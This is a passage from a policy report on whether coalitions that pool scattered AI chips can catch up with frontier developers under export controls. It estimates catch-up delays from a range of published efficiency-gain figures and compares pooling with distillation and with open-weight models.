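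The formula assumes that the coalition's compute stays constant. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years. A coalition that spent the same amount each year on new runs, and could buy the newest chips, would close a tenfold gap in 1.6 years instead of 2.1. The assumption is therefore pessimistic for organisations in unrestricted countries, but it is roughly what the controls are meant to achieve in restricted countries.

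The same assumptions show why reaching a fixed capability isn't the same as catching up. If methods improve threefold a year for everyone and leaders also use five times as much compute each year, a coalition with a constant stock advances in a year as far as the frontier does in

ln(3) / ln(3 × 5) ≈ 0.41 years

or about five months. It keeps reaching capabilities that it once lacked, and it keeps falling further behind.

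### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

The delay is only as certain as the yearly efficiency gain, and researchers disagree widely about that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale by combining results from 38 tests. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same:

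capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the methods, which rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold. But the estimate is fourfold from the Llama 2 family alone and twentyfold from Llama 3.1. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress was 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, counting the improvements they could identify and assuming that compute kept growing. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. It uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. Its forecast for the following year is 20-fold,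 with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 200. It gives threefold a year as the standard earlier estimate, for pre-training between 2012 and 2023.

The published estimates in Epoch AI's review run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The reviewer guesses tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and admits that his guess might change from day to day.

The table shows what these estimates imply. The last column uses the twenty institutions and the same 10% to 50% loss.

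| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Delay with a tenfold gap | Delay with a thousandfold gap | Time saved by pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 9.3 years | 3.1 to 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | Standard earlier estimate | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 2.1 to 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0 year | 3.0 years | 1.0 to 1.3 years |
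| 20-fold | MIRI | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 0.8 to 1.0 years |

One comparison suggests that a coalition can't count on the industry's average gain in training efficiency. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, released in 2023, with 1.75 times less compute. The two models are a little more than two and a half years apart, so the gain was only about 1.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap would take eleven years to close. But the comparison covers only two models, and Covenant-72B's figure includes any efficiency it lost by training over the internet. A better-funded team might have done much more with the same chips.

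One likely reason is data. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that most of the measured progress may come from better training text rather than better algorithms, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, which a coalition can't download. Leading developers also publish less about their methods than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

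### What is a delay worth?

A tenfold gap, which gives a delay of one to two years at sixfold or threefold gains, is most useful if somebody uses the time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find software vulnerabilities before others can exploit them. A two-year delay might then remove much of the danger from cyberattacks. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a superior model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. In that case the delay only postpones the danger, unless governments prepare in some other way.

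Harithas describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) will dominate for generations. If they are right, even a one-year delay could decide the outcome, and it would hardly matter that a coalition got there later. If the advantage fades once others catch up, a year's delay gives the leader about a year's advantage.

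Harithas also expects China to hide its breakthroughs, so the United States may learn of them one or two years late, which is nearly as long as the delay itself. But governments can start preparing before they hear of a coalition's success. The delay begins when an American company first reaches the capability, so they can start then.

### Limiting use at scale

Pooling does the least damage to the controls if their purpose is to limit how much a rival can use AI. Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't by itself spread its capabilities widely, because most organisations can't afford the specialised chips needed to run it at scale. Pooling doesn't add any chips, so ten data centres that each run a copy of a model can answer as many requests separately as together.

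The exception is a member with too few chips to hold the model. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs at least thirteen H100s to hold it, so a volunteer with one card would need partners, while a university with 1,000 would not. Toth and Oprisa tested a system that divides a model among three machines connected over the public internet, at sizes of up to 75.8 billion parameters. The largest sizes tested the connection and the software, since the models they trained to measure quality were far smaller. If such systems work well, they would help people with little hardware use large models, but a country's total capacity would still depend on its chips.

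A joint training run actually reduces use while it lasts. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Suppose the twenty institutions used their 20,000 H100s to serve a model with 100 billion parameters, and the chips achieved a tenth of their peak speed. They could produce

(20,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1) / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 10 million tokens a second

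which is about 850 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. The members would give this up for 90 days to train one model. Universities might not have that many users, but a company with a popular product would notice the loss immediately.

A coalition that puts every chip into one run also has none left for experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents University of Chicago research which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, and couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions. The coalition would depend on others to publish such advances, which may lower its yearly efficiency gain and lengthen the delay. Small experiments don't require pooling, because each member can run its own. Pooling could help with large ones, if the members were willing to use a joint run to test an idea that might fail.

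Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips best, and it may improve models a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. But these models use far more compute to answer each question. A coalition that used reinforcement learning to make up for a weak base model would therefore need more chips to run the model, and a limit on use would affect it more.

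A fixed stock of chips becomes more useful as software improves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate technical improvements in running models from price competition and cheaper hardware, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes its result as about threefold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do about three times as much work of a given quality after a year. But companies that can buy new hardware gain from better chips as well as better software. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A coalition with no new chips would have seen its share of that capacity fall by more than three-quarters.

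### Other ways of catching up

If a coalition or a Chinese company produces a model close to the frontier, the reason may be distillation rather than pooling. Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's output, and it can save more compute than a large coalition adds. Epoch AI's reviewer cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That is a 33-fold saving, compared with a 10- to 18-fold gain from pooling for each of the twenty institutions. If efficiency triples every year, a 33-fold saving equals more than three years of progress.

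DistilBERT was a small model by present standards, and the saving for a frontier model could be quite different. Distillation also requires an existing model to learn from, so a developer that distils the leaders' models can follow them closely but can't use their output to get far ahead. Distillation therefore undermines a policy of denial more than a policy of keeping a lead. It also weakens limits on use, because the distilled model is often smaller and needs fewer chips to run.

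Using open-weight models is even quicker. By Epoch AI's measure, they were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, while the twenty institutions would need more than a year to match Grok 4, even with sixfold gains.

These routes also make it hard to judge what pooling has achieved. INTELLECT-2's scores came mostly from the open-weight model it started from, and even Covenant-72B's training text could include other models' output. A fair test would compare a coalition's model with what its members could have made separately from the same open-weight models and data.

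Pooling would matter more if the other routes closed. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to become a more important source of capable models if companies that now release weights stop doing so. The leading companies are also trying to prevent distillation. If both routes closed, an organisation short of chips would have to train its own model, and the delay formula would describe its position much better than it does now.
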